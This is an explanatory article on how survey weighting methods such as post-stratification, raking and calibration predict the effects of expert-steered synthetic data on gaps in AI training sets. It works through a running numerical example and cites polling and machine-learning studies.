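# Filling gaps in AI training data with expert-steered synthetic data: what survey weighting predicts

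## What survey samples and training sets have in common

Expert-steered synthetic data is artificial AI training data that specialists, such as doctors or linguists, help to specify and check. Developers use it when their real data contain too few examples of some group, language or situation. Survey statisticians have a closely related problem, because the people who answer a poll rarely match the population the pollster wants to describe. Their theory explains how to correct the mismatch, how much the correction reduces precision, and when it fails. We can use that theory to make predictions about training data and test them with experiments on trained models.

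The best-known polling failure is the magazine *Literary Digest*'s forecast of the 1936 US presidential election. According to the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the magazine's list held 10 million people, whose names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting for Survey Nonresponse and Sampling Bias* (Caughey, Berinsky and colleagues, 2020) explains that the list leaned Republican, and so did the people on it who replied. George Gallup and other pollsters called the result correctly with much smaller samples built to match the electorate on visible traits. Reaching people has become harder since then. Gallup's response rate had fallen to 28% by 1997 and to 7% by 2017. In 2016, pollsters interviewed too few white men with little education, which was one reason they underestimated Donald Trump's vote in several key states.

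Training data often come from the web or from records kept for another purpose, so their gaps are seldom deliberate. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites a review of the US patient groups used to train clinical AI models. The review found that 71% of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and that 34 states contributed no patients.

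### Terms and a running example

The *target population* is the people, cases or requests that the data should represent. For the *Digest* it was the voters of 1936, and for a medical chatbot it might be every question patients will ask it. A *cell* is a subgroup defined by one or more variables, such as women over 65 or medical questions in Hausa. A *margin* is the known total or share of the target population in each category of a variable. Census totals for men and women are a margin, but you can't tell from them how many women are over 65.

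A *weight* is a number that sets how much one record counts in an estimate or in a training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). *Coverage* is whether a cell has any real records in the data, or enough of them. Survey statisticians use "coverage error" to mean the mismatch between the target population and the list they sample from. A *synthetic record* is a training example produced by a model, simulator or rule rather than observed in the world.

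Suppose a data set has 1,000 records, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, but the target population is 60% A and 40% B. In both the records and the population, 20% of A and 50% of B have no health insurance. The data set therefore includes 180 uninsured people from A and 50 from B, or 23% of the total, while the true figure is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50%, or 32%. The rate within each group is right, so the entire nine-point error comes from the mix of groups, and adding 10,000 records from the same source would not reduce it.

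### Estimating a share and learning a rule

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, also use health insurance to distinguish survey research from collecting training data. A survey researcher who asks a sample of adults about their insurance wants one number, the share of the population without it, whereas someone who collects labelled examples for a model wants patterns that will predict the labels of new cases.

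Because of this difference in purpose, a skew has different effects in surveys and in training. In a survey estimate, each group counts according to its size, and an error in A can cancel an opposite error in B. A trained model makes a separate prediction for every case, so its accuracy on A doesn't help a person in B. The harm from the 900/100 split depends on how much the two groups have in common. If the same signs point to the same label in both, the model also learns about B from the A records, and the skew hardly matters. If the signs differ and the model is flexible enough to learn both patterns, the main problem is the small number of B records, and their ratio to the A records matters less. A model too simple to fit both patterns must trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on the other, and the ratio determines which group it fits better.

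Testing a model is much closer to surveying, because an error rate is an estimate of a population share. Suppose a model errs on 10% of A cases and 30% of B cases. Its error rate is 12% on test records with the 900/100 mix, but 18% in the target population. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with a US health survey that deliberately includes extra older adults and minority respondents. The paper's model predicts diabetes and is scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it. The score was 0.782 on the unweighted respondents and 0.809 after weighting them to the US population. The gap is small and the confidence intervals overlap slightly, but both scores are valid because they describe different groups, the survey's respondents and the US population.

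Survey respondents usually report on themselves, whereas labellers usually judge something else, such as a photograph or a chatbot's answer. Labelled data therefore have two populations to match, the things that people judge and the people who judge them. Eckman and colleagues require the labels to reflect the population's views across the items as a whole, but not on every single item. Which population to weight to is far from settled, and Eckman (2025) listed it in a keynote as a question that needs more research.

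### When a skewed sample can speak for a population

If a statistician draws people at random from the whole population and everyone responds, the sample matches the population on average, even on variables that nobody measured. Without random selection, that guarantee is gone. In *Theory and practice in non-probability surveys*, Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues (2017) looked for a substitute in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, often where no experiment was possible. They arrived at three conditions, which Mercer (2017) defines briefly in *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling*.

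*Exchangeability* means that, within a cell, the people in the sample resemble the people missing from it. More exactly, it means the researcher has measured every variable related to both being in the sample and the outcome. In the running example, the 100 people from B must be uninsured at the same rate as everyone else in B. If the pollster found them through a clinic's mailing list, their rate is probably different, and counting each of them more heavily only gives more influence to people who don't represent B.

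*Positivity* means that every kind of person with a distinctive outcome has some chance of being in the sample. If B includes recent migrants whom the pollster could not reach, and few of them have insurance, the sample has no records of them to weight up.

*Composition* means that the mix in the sample matches the mix in the population, or that the analyst can adjust it to match. To adjust it, the analyst has to know that the population is 60/40.

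A sample can be badly skewed and still meet all three conditions. Before the 2012 US presidential election, Wang and colleagues polled users of the Xbox games console, of whom 93% were male and only 1% were 65 or older. Their adjusted estimates were closer to the national vote than the polling average was. Mercer attributes this success to the three conditions. The researchers knew each respondent's party, a powerful predictor of the vote. They had 345,000 respondents, including about 3,400 in the oldest group. They also had the party composition of the electorate from a 2008 exit poll, which pollsters usually lack.

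Most samples of this kind do worse. In his dissertation, *Selection Bias in Nonprobability Surveys*, Mercer divided the bias of ten such surveys among the three conditions, using six measures of civic engagement and a large government survey as the benchmark. A large majority of the bias came from a lack of exchangeability, meaning that people in the samples differed from people outside them of the same age, sex, race, education and region. Correcting for those five variables could not remove that difference.

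The conditions apply to training data with little change. A developer who has 100 medical questions in Hausa can ask whether they resemble the questions Hausa speakers will ask the system or are, say, translations of an English exam. The developer can also ask whether any of them concern childbirth, and what share of future requests will be in Hausa. Once that share is known, synthetic records make it easy to match, since anyone can generate as many as needed. They help less easily with the other two conditions. To fill an empty cell, the generator (the model or procedure that produces the records) needs information from outside the data set, and a generator that imitates 100 unrepresentative questions will produce more unrepresentative ones.

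### What "representative" can mean

People trying to repair a data set usually say they want it to be representative, a word that has been contentious for over a century. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer told the International Statistical Institute that a carefully chosen part of a population could reflect the whole in miniature, as Statistics Canada's *The First Controversy* recounts. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the word's later history in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied it to the method of sampling instead of the sample, and the theory that grew from his work requires the statistician to know each unit's chance of selection. Yang and Kim (2020) still use the word this way in *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling*. By that standard, even the 900/100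 data set could count as representative if someone had deliberately drawn A more heavily, at a known rate.

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller tried to sort out the usage in four papers around 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard take six meanings from the first of these:

- praise for the data, without any argument behind it
- the absence of selective forces
- a miniature of the population
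- a typical or ideal member of it
- coverage of its variety
- a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer describes later

The textbook chapter *Statistics and language* puts the count for the whole series at nine, all of them in common use.

The number of records needed to fill a gap depends on which meaning of "representative" is used. If the 900 records from A stay, a miniature of the 60/40 population needs 600 records from B, which is 500 more than the existing 100. Equal numbers per group, which some writers on machine learning also call representative, require 800 more. Coverage requires only enough B records to meet a chosen minimum, so a minimum of 150 would require 50 more.

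Chasalow and Levy find the same split in uses of the phrase "representation bias". Some authors use it when a sample's proportions are wrong. Others use it when a model performs badly on a small group even though the group's share of the data is correct, in which case a faithful miniature is part of the problem. Dataset builders mostly appeal to coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in a special track of the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Coverage appeared in 66 of them and the miniature in 15.

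They also measured how the choice of sample affects a model. From census records of 156,532 Californians they drew samples of 31,306 and trained a linear regression on each to predict income (on a logarithmic scale). A miniature, matched on age, sex and race, did almost as well as the full data, with a mean squared error of 0.7915 against 0.7912. A sample that favoured rare kinds of people had an error of 0.8321, about 5% worse, but it narrowed the gap between the incomes the model predicted for White and for Native American people from 0.24 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. White people make up 62.2% of the data and Native American people 0.9%. Another way of sampling for variety raised the error less, to 0.7989, but narrowed the gap only to 0.21.

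Predictions can be similar for two groups and still be inaccurate for the smaller one, although a second measure, which takes people's actual incomes into account, also improved. Linear regression is also a simple model that has to compromise between groups. The trade-off would probably be milder with a more flexible model.

### Expert-steered augmentation

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with new records made from, or modelled on, the existing ones. In *expert-steered augmentation*, people who know the domain decide which cells receive synthetic records, how many, under what constraints, or which of the results to keep. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024) set out this idea in *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts*. They argue that automatic augmentation tries to preserve the statistical properties of the original data, and so can preserve its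 skew. It also produces impossible cases, such as a patient recorded as having a high level of obesity and a body mass index under 18, which is underweight.

They propose four tasks for the expert, and designed screens for them with five healthcare specialists. The expert first checks how many records each category has and how well the model performs on it. The expert then requests new records that meet several constraints at once, such as 50 diabetic patients aged 50 to 60 with high cholesterol and high blood pressure. After the generator runs, the expert removes records that do not fit. The expert can also change values in a doubtful record to see how the model's prediction and confidence change.

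The expert finds the gaps with two measures, both taken from earlier work. The *representation rate* of a group is its number of records divided by the number in the largest group. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of 600 job applicants, of whom 100 have a high-school degree, 300 a bachelor's and 200 a master's; the rates are 0.33, 1.0 and 0.67. They use *data coverage* to mean a minimum number of records that every group should reach. If the minimum is 150, the high-school group falls short.

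Neither measure uses any information about the target population. In the running example, B has a representation rate of 100/900, or 0.11. A sample that matched the 60/40 population would have a rate of 0.67, and only equal numbers would bring it to 1. Bhattacharya and colleagues write that augmentation makes a data set both more balanced and more representative of the real world, but beyond a certain point these aims conflict. If an expert keeps adding B records until the rate reaches 1, the data match the population's proportions after the first 500, and the remaining 300 make the data less like the population. A survey statistician would stop at 500 because the proportions then match the census. In the 2024 proposal, the expert decides when to stop by judging how many records the model needs.

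## Reweighting a sample to known population totals

After a poll closes, a survey statistician can rarely go back and interview the 500 people missing from group B. The usual remedy is to keep the records as they are and change how much each one counts. Post-stratification is the simplest way to choose these weights. Raking and survey calibration extend it to surveys with more variables, or with less information about the population.

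### Post-stratification

Post-stratification weights each record by its cell's share of the population divided by that cell's share of the sample. In the running example, A makes up 60% of the population and 90% of the sample, so each A record gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or 0.667. Each B record gets 0.4/0.1, or 4.

Suppose 30% of A and 60% of B answer yes to a survey question. That is 270 people from A and 60 from B, or 33% of the sample. After weighting, the 270 count as 180 and the 60 count as 240, so the estimate rises to 42%. The same two weights correct the share of uninsured people from 23% to 32%, and they can be used for any other question in the survey.

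These weights add up to 1,000, the size of the sample. *balance*, a software package from Meta (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), scales them to the size of the population instead. For a population of one million, the weights would be 667 and 4,000, the number of people each record represents.

The "post" in "post-stratification" means the grouping happens after sampling. Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, complains that pollsters use the term too loosely. To post-stratify by race, age, gender, education and income, a pollster would need population counts for every combination of the five. Kolenikov considers anything beyond a two-way table a big stretch unless the sample is well into the thousands.

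Suppose the 100 people sampled from B fail the exchangeability condition because too many of them are young. 80 of them are under 50, compared with half of B's population. In B, 55% of people under 50 say yes and 80% of older people do, so the overall figure is 60% in the sample but 67.5% in the population. In A, 600 of the 900 records come from people under 50, again compared with half of the population, but age makes no difference to the answer. The true figure for the whole population is then 45%, but weighting by group alone gives only 42%.

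A statistician who knew the sizes of all four cells could post-stratify on them and reach 45%. But each of the 20 older people from B would get a weight of 10, and Kolenikov recommends at least 50 respondents per cell. Often nobody knows the cell sizes, because the age counts come from one file and the group counts from another.

### Raking

Raking needs only the margins. Suppose the statistician knows that 60% of the population is in group A and half is under 50, but not how the two combine. Raking post-stratifies on group, then on age, then on group again, because each adjustment disturbs the one before. The table shows how the weighted number of people in each cell changes. The targets are 600 for A and 500 for people under 50.

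| Step | A, under 50 | A, 50+ | B, under 50 | B, 50+ | All A | All under 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 600 | 300 | 80 | 20 | 900 | 680 |
| Round 1, match group | 400 | 200 | 320 | 80 | 600 | 720 |
| Round 1, match age | 277.8 | 357.1 | 222.2 | 142.9 | 634.9 | 500 |
| Round 2, match group | 262.5 | 337.5 | 243.5 | 156.5 | 600 | 506.0 |
| Round 2, match age | 259.4 | 341.6 | 240.6 | 158.4 | 601.0 | 500 |
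| Round 3, match group | 259.0 | 341.0 | 241.2 | 158.8 | 600 | 500.2 |
| Round 3, match age | 258.9 | 341.1 | 241.1 | 158.9 | 600.0 | 500 |

After the third round, both margins match their targets to within a tenth of a person. Software usually stops when the margins are close enough, when the weights stop changing, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The raked estimate is 44%, better than 42% but still short of 45%. The sample has two younger people for every older one in A and four for every older one in B, so the ratio in B is twice the ratio in A. Raking multiplies each record's weight by one factor for its group and another for its age, so the ratio in B is still twice the ratio in A afterward. In the population the two ratios are equal, so the raked sample ends up with 159 older people from B where there should be 200.

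How much this matters depends on how strong such interactions are. Kolenikov simulated a survey of university alumni and raked it by graduating year and type of degree. The cells held between 3,000 and 12,000 people, and the raked totals missed each cell's true count by 46. He warns that the match was close because his simulation had no strong interaction between the two variables.

### Survey calibration

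Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, treated all these methods as answers to one question: which weights reproduce the known totals while staying as close as possible to the starting weights? Write dₖ for the starting weight of record k. In a random sample this is one divided by the person's chance of selection, and in the running example it is 1 for everyone. Write xₖ for the list of calibration variables, such as (1, 0) for a member of A and (0, 1) for a member of B, and t for the list of known totals. The task is then to choose new weights wₖ that minimise

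Σ (wₖ − dₖ)² / 2dₖ, subject to Σ wₖxₖ = t.

The standard tool for a problem with constraints is the Lagrange multiplier. It subtracts each constraint from the quantity to be minimised, multiplied by an unknown number, and λ is the list of these numbers:

Σ (wₖ − dₖ)² / 2dₖ − λ′(Σ wₖxₖ − t).

Setting the derivative with respect to wₖ to zero gives (wₖ − dₖ)/dₖ = λ′xₖ, and therefore

wₖ = dₖ(1 + λ′xₖ).

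To find λ, put these weights back into the constraint. The result is t = Σ dₖxₖ + Tλ, where T = Σ dₖxₖxₖ′, so that

λ = T⁻¹(t − Σ dₖxₖ).

λ is the gap between the known totals and the sample's totals, divided by T, a measure of how much information the sample has on each variable. In the running example, the gaps are 600 − 900 = −300 for A and 400 − 100 = 300 for B, and T holds the sample counts, 900 and 100. So λ is −1/3 for A and 3 for B, which gives the post-stratification weights, 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.667 and 1 + 3 = 4. Any other reasonable measure of distance would give the same weights, because when the cells don't overlap, each cell's known total fixes its weight.

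Raking uses a different distance, wₖ log(wₖ/dₖ) − wₖ + dₖ, for which the same steps give wₖ = dₖ exp(λ′xₖ). For a person in one group and one age band, the exponential is the product of a group factor and an age factor, which raking finds by alternating between the margins. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan, who introduced raking to survey work in 1940, apparently thought that it solved the squared-distance problem, but Deming noted in 1943 that it does not.

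The two solutions can differ widely. With both margins in the example, the squared distance gives younger and older people weights of 0.33 and 1.35 in A, and 3.80 and 4.81 in B. Raking gives them 0.43 and 1.14 in A, and 3.01 and 7.94 in B. The resulting estimates are 42.4% with the squared distance and 44.0% with raking.

The linear solution can produce negative weights. If only a quarter of the population were under 50, each younger A record in the example would get a weight of −0.06, so a yes from one of them would lower the estimated number of people who say yes. Raking keeps every weight positive but can make some of them extremely large. Deville and Särndal therefore added versions that keep the ratio of new to old weight between two limits. France's national statistical institute, INSEE, uses such limits in its annual surveys of companies. According to Sautory's *Calibration Techniques*,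 the ratio has to stay between 0.5 and 2. If no solution exists, the statisticians first widen the limits and then merge business sectors. The running example has no solution within the initial limits, because B needs a ratio of 4.

Deville and Särndal also proved that in large samples the choice of distance hardly affects the estimate. The proof assumes a random sample with known chances of selection, so the sample differs from the population totals only by chance, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows. In the running example, more records from the same source would not close the gap. Skinner points out in *Calibration Weighting And Non-Sampling Errors* that when people fail to respond, each distance suits a different pattern of response. Raking is right when a person's chance of being in the sample is a group factor times an age factor. In the example, younger people are twice as likely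 as older people to be in the sample in group A and four times as likely in group B, so raking cannot be exactly right. Training data collected from the web are much more like this example than like a random sample, so a developer using these methods should expect the choice of distance to matter.

### The regression inside the weights

The linear solution can also be read as a regression. Multiply each weight by the person's answer, yₖ, and add up. The estimated total is

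Σ wₖyₖ = Σ dₖyₖ + (t − Σ dₖxₖ)′b, where b = T⁻¹ Σ dₖxₖyₖ.

The numbers in b are the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the answers on the calibration variables. *Deville and Särndal's calibration* (Devaud and Tillé, 2019) sets out the proof that the calibrated estimate is the generalised regression estimator, which statisticians had earlier derived in a different way. If the known totals include the size of the population, as they do whenever the cells cover everyone, the estimate reduces to t′b. The statistician could then get the same estimate without the weights by fitting the regression to the sample, predicting the answer of every person in the population and adding up the predictions. In the running example, the regression predicts 0.3 for members of A and 0.6 for members of B, so the average over a 60/40 population is 0.42.

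Choosing what to weight on therefore means choosing a regression model, even if nobody writes it down. Weighting on two margins corresponds to a model in which group and age have separate effects that add up. Fitted to the 1,000 records, this model gives an effect of 1.9 percentage points for being 50 or over, because nine-tenths of the records come from A, where age makes no difference. Because the real effect in B is much larger, at 25 points, linear calibration on both margins raises the estimate only from 42% to 42.4%. Deville and Särndal found that, in general, the error left after calibrating on margins comes from the part of the cell averages that an additive model can't fit. When that part is close to zero, weighting on the margins works almost as well as weighting on the full table.

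A poor model does less harm when the sample is random. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) reviews estimators that take the average prediction for the population and add the weighted average of the prediction errors in the sample. Suppose a useless model predicts 33% for everyone. It is 3 points too high for A and 27 points too low for B. Weighting those errors by 0.6 and 0.4 gives a correction of 9 points, and the estimate is again 42%. A better model makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate is correct on average even with a bad one. The model can be a random forest or a neural network, as long as the statistician trains it on one part of the sample and measures its errors on another.

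This protection depends on knowing each person's chance of selection. If the chances are unknown, the statistician has to estimate them, and the result depends on how good that second model is. Nobody knows the chance that a given web page or medical question ended up in a training set, so a developer can't count on the correction to make up for a bad model.

One practical advantage of weights over separate predictions is that a single set works for the whole survey, whereas each question needs its own regression or random forest. Devaud and Tillé believe this is largely why Deville and Särndal's version caught on. Almost all surveys in official statistics now use calibration.

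### Many variables and few records

Post-stratification is not feasible with eight variables. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, 2021) uses a poll of 2,062 people from October 2016, before the US presidential election. Crossing variables such as education, income, religion, race, sex, age, party and region produced 12,347 cells, and those with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population. Raking was possible, but it matches only the margins, and the voters missing from that year's polls were distinguished by a combination of race, education and region.

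Their method, multilevel calibration, is a compromise. It matches every margin exactly and the combinations approximately, by minimising

(mismatch in the combinations)² / λ + the sum of the squared weights.

Here λ is a number the analyst chooses, not the multiplier in the earlier derivation. When λ is very large, the mismatch hardly counts and the result is raking. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches full post-stratification, where that is possible. The second term discourages large weights, which make an estimate less precise. The value chosen for the 2016 poll achieved 95% of the possible improvement in matching the combinations.

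The estimated Republican vote was 42.5% with raking and 47.5% with post-stratification on a few merged cells. In simulations based on the same election, matching pairs of variables reduced the overall error. Matching combinations of three or four variables reduced the bias further, but the loss of precision outweighed the gain.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification can also deal with thin cells. It predicts the average answer in every cell, then combines the predictions using the population counts. The prediction for a cell with few records is pulled towards the answers of people with the same age, education or region in other cells. In the running example, 80% of the 20 older people from B say yes, the additive regression predicts 61%, and a multilevel model would predict a figure in between. For an empty cell, the prediction comes entirely from patterns in other cells. Ben-Michael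 and colleagues show that multilevel calibration gives the same estimate as multilevel regression with post-stratification if the weights may take any value, including negative ones.

### Effective sample size and trimming

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few people now have a large say in it. The statistician Leslie Kish gave the usual measure of the loss. If each answer varies by the same amount, σ², and the answers are unrelated to one another, the variance of a weighted average is σ² Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted average of n answers has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

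n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

In the running example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 900 × 0.444 + 100 × 16, or 2,000. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/2,000, or 500, which means the weighted sample of 1,000 people is only as precise as an ordinary random sample of 500.

The same formula shows the price of each way of dealing with age in the example, where the true figure is 45%.

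| Weighting | Largest weight | Estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 33.0% | 1,000 |
| Post-stratification on group | 4 | 42.0% | 500 |
| Linear calibration on both margins | 4.8 | 42.4% | 450 |
| Raking on both margins | 7.9 | 44.0% | 402 |
| Post-stratification on all four cells | 10 | 45.0% | 339 |

Real surveys show the same exchange. In the 2016 poll, the effective sample size was 1,431 with raking and 1,099 with multilevel calibration.

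Kish's formula is an approximation that assumes the weights are fixed and unrelated to the answers. Sarig and colleagues note that it can mislead when answers vary more in some groups than in others. For the yes-or-no question weighted by group alone, an exact calculation gives an effective sample size of about 520, compared with 500 from Kish's formula.

Weighting by group is worth the loss of precision if the groups differ enough. It raises the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) from about 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points. If B really is at 60%, weighting also removes a bias of nine points, which outweighs the added error. If B were at 32% and A at 30%, the bias would be only 0.6 points, and the unweighted estimate would on average be closer to the truth. Under survey theory, an imbalance is therefore worth correcting only if it involves a variable that affects the answer.

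Weight trimming gives up some of the correction to recover precision. The statistician caps the largest weights, then rescales all the weights to keep their sum the same. If the cap in the running example is 3, the rescaled weights are 0.74 and 3.33, and B counts for a third of the sample instead of 40%. The effective sample size rises from 500 to 623, while the estimate falls from 42% to 40%. With 1,000 records, the new bias of two points outweighs the gain in precision. With 200 records in the same proportions, the trimmed and untrimmed estimates would have about the same overall error, and with fewer still, trimming would reduce it.

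A correction can also stop short of the target without an explicit cap. In the simulated survey Sarig and colleagues use to demonstrate their package, the average happiness score was 48.6 in the sample of 1,000 and 56.3 in the population. Weighting raised the estimate to 53.4 and cut the effective sample size to 527. The remaining gap was partly deliberate, because the package restrains the model behind the weights to keep the weights from becoming too extreme.

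No choice of weights adds information about B. A weight of 4 makes 100 people count as 400, but all the data on B still come from those 100. The same would be true if a developer duplicated the B records until there were 600 in total. Kish's formula would then give an effective sample size of 1,500, because every copy would be counted as a new person.

### Where the totals come from

Most control totals come from censuses, population registers, administrative files and large surveys. Sautory says a variable can be used only if the survey recorded it for every respondent and the statistician knows its population total. The survey and the source of the total must also measure the same thing at the same time for the same population.

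Specialists choose the variables, and the list can be long. For its survey of households' use of information technology, INSEE weighted its mainland France sample on combinations of sex, age and qualifications, and on social category, region, size of town, household type and nationality. Adding variables makes the weighted sample agree with more of the published figures, but Devaud and Tillé call it an abuse to calibrate on too many "for aesthetic reasons". A variable that predicts who responds but is unrelated to their answers makes the weights more uneven without removing any bias.

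Many totals are estimates. The technology survey takes its totals from the previous year's French Labour Force Survey. INSEE's rule of thumb allows a survey to supply totals for another if its sample is ten times larger. Deville and Särndal describe statisticians doing the same with a French employment survey of about 130,000 people. The statisticians treated the survey's margins as true and ignored its less reliable cell counts.

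The running example suggests the rule is cautious. Suppose the 60/40 split came from a separate random survey. Because A and B differ by 30 points on the question, each point of error in B's share moves the estimate by 0.3 points. If the other survey had 10,000 respondents, this error would add about 0.5% to the variance of the final estimate. With 1,000 respondents it would add about 5%, and with 100 it would add about 46%.

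A systematic error in the totals is more serious because using a larger source does not reduce it. If B's real share is 35% but the register's figure is 40%, the weighted estimate is 1.5 points too high, however many people the survey reaches. The effective sample size does not reflect this error.

Skinner discusses a harder case, in which the totals are right but the survey measures something slightly different. Post-stratifying Britain's Labour Force Survey on official counts of people claiming unemployment benefit might have cut the variance of its unemployment estimate by 35%. But some claimants don't mention their claims to interviewers. The weights would have scaled up those who did to match the official count of all claimants, while the others stayed in the sample as unemployed people without a claim. The estimate would have counted some unemployed people twice and could have been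 12% too high, a bias that would have far outweighed the gain in precision.

A developer could make the same mistake with languages. Suppose the total for Hausa comes from counting users' requests by hand, but an automatic detector sorts the training records and misses half of the Hausa ones. The weights would scale the detected half up to the full Hausa share, while the missed half stayed in the data under another label. The model would then train on too much Hausa, even though every margin appeared to match.

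Sometimes the two errors cancel. Skinner's main example is a survey of British opticians, who reported 1.579 million sight tests paid for by the National Health Service in one quarter, while administrative records showed 1.672 million. Scaling the survey up by 5.9% to match also raised the estimate of private tests from 1.578 million to 1.670 million. This correction is right if the opticians forgot to record both kinds of test equally often, but if the administrative count was too high, it introduces an error into a private-test estimate that was fine before. The data alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct, and Skinner recommends investigating how the survey was carried out.

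When some totals are more reliable than others, statisticians can match them more strictly. For a 2014 survey of the incomes of people aged 18 to 24, INSEE had fully reliable totals only for the number of men and women of each age. Administrative files also gave counts of students, scholarship holders and recipients of housing benefit, but some of these counted people twice or used slightly different definitions. INSEE matched the age and sex totals exactly and the others only approximately, which also kept the ratio of new to old weights between 0.2 and 1.8. The software doesn't let users set in advance how far the result may miss a total, so the statisticians adjusted the settings by trial and error until the result looked satisfactory.

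## Where survey weighting fails and what that predicts for training data

Weights can match every known total exactly and still leave most of the error. How much they help depends on which variables the statistician adjusts for and on whether the people in each cell resemble the people missing from it.

### Choosing the variables

In *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, Little and Vartivarian (2005) showed that the effect of adjusting for a variable depends on how closely it is tied to whether people respond and to what they answer. Statisticians often describe weighting for nonresponse as a trade of less bias for more variance, which is therefore too simple.

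| | Weak link to the answer | Strong link to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak link to response** | Little effect on bias or variance | Little effect on bias; variance falls |
| **Strong link to response** | Little effect on bias; variance rises | Bias falls; variance tends to fall |

The harmful case is at the bottom left, where uneven weights cost precision without removing any bias.

The top right is more surprising, because weighting improves an estimate that was already unbiased. A random sample of 1,000 people from the 60/40 population might by chance contain 620 people from A instead of the expected 600, and weighting on group corrects for this. If 30% of A and 60% of B say yes, the correction lowers the variance by about 9%. If 10% of A and 90% of B say yes, the correction lowers the variance by about 63%.

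At the bottom right, weighting tends to reduce variance but does not always do so. In the running example, it removes the bias but raises the standard error. With weights this uneven, the variance would fall only if group membership explained more than about half of the variation in the answers, but it explains less than a tenth.

Little and Vartivarian also ran simulations with ten cells and a true average of 26.4. In one set, they drew samples of 400 people, about half of whom responded. When the variable was strongly related to both response and outcome, weighting cut the typical error from 7.0 to 1.1. The gain came entirely from removing bias, and the chance error rose slightly. When the variable was strongly related to response but unrelated to the outcome, weighting raised the typical error from 1.1 to 1.7.

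Weighting can also make bias worse. Suppose the 100 people from B came from a clinic's mailing list, and 60% of them said yes, but only 30% of everyone in B would, the same as in A. The true figure for the population is then 30%. The unweighted estimate of 33% is three points too high, and the weighted estimate of 42% is twelve points too high. The data would look the same as in the original example, so a statistician could not tell from the sample alone which case applied.

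### How much bias weighting removed from online polls

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested how far weighting can repair samples of people who volunteer for online surveys (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018, *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*). In the summer of 2016, three companies each supplied more than 10,000 respondents, who all answered the same questionnaire. It included 24 questions for which high-quality government surveys provided reliable answers.

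The researchers drew repeated subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people. They weighted each one using raking, matching (finding a similar respondent for each person in a population file and discarding the rest), propensity weighting (estimating each person's chance of being in the sample) and combinations of the three. They applied every method twice, first adjusting for age, sex, education, race and region, then adding party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian.

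Before weighting, the estimates were wrong by an average of 8.4 percentage points. No procedure brought the average below 6 points, so even the best removed only about 30% of the bias.

The choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of method. Adding the political variables reduced the average bias by a further 1.4 points, while the most elaborate method never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. The political variables helped most on questions closely related to them. On questions about political engagement, the average bias was 22.3 points before weighting, 19.4 after adjusting for demographics and 10.6 after adding the political variables. On questions about personal finance, the political variables made the estimates slightly worse. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from Little and Vartivarian's table.

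Larger samples did not reduce the bias. With raking on both sets of variables, it averaged 6.3 points at both 2,000 and 8,000 respondents. The calculated margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5, so the larger survey's estimates would have looked more precise even though they were just as biased.

The experiment has limits. The government surveys contain errors of their own, and Mercer and colleagues did not test multilevel regression with post-stratification. Their population file was also partly synthetic, because matching and propensity weighting require complete records of individual people and the main census survey doesn't ask about party or religion. The researchers used a statistical model to fill in those variables from other surveys, and any mistake in that model would have affected the weights.

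### Why a tiny correlation can ruin a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the error of an unweighted average. Let yᵢ be the answer of person i in a population of N people, and let Rᵢ be 1 if the data include that person and 0 if they don't. The data then hold n = ΣRᵢ people, a fraction f = n/N of the population. The sample average is ΣRᵢyᵢ / ΣRᵢ. Dividing the top and bottom by N turns this into the population mean of Ry divided by f. Subtracting the true average, ȳ, gives the error:

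error = (mean of Ry − f × ȳ) / f.

Because f is the mean of R, the top line is the covariance of R and y across the population. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R, which is always 0 or 1, is √(f(1 − f)). Writing ρ for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of the answers gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The first factor, ρ, is the *data defect correlation*. It measures how closely a person's answer is related to whether the data include that person. The second, often called data deficiency, depends on how much of the population is missing. The third is the difficulty of the problem, since an average is harder to estimate when people's answers vary more.

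Suppose the population in the running example is one million. Then f is 0.001 and the second factor is 31.6. The true share of people who say yes is 42%, so σ is √(0.42 × 0.58), or 0.494. The unweighted estimate of 33% is nine points too low, so ρ is −0.09 / (31.6 × 0.494), or −0.006. A correlation too small to see on a scatter plot can therefore produce a nine-point error.

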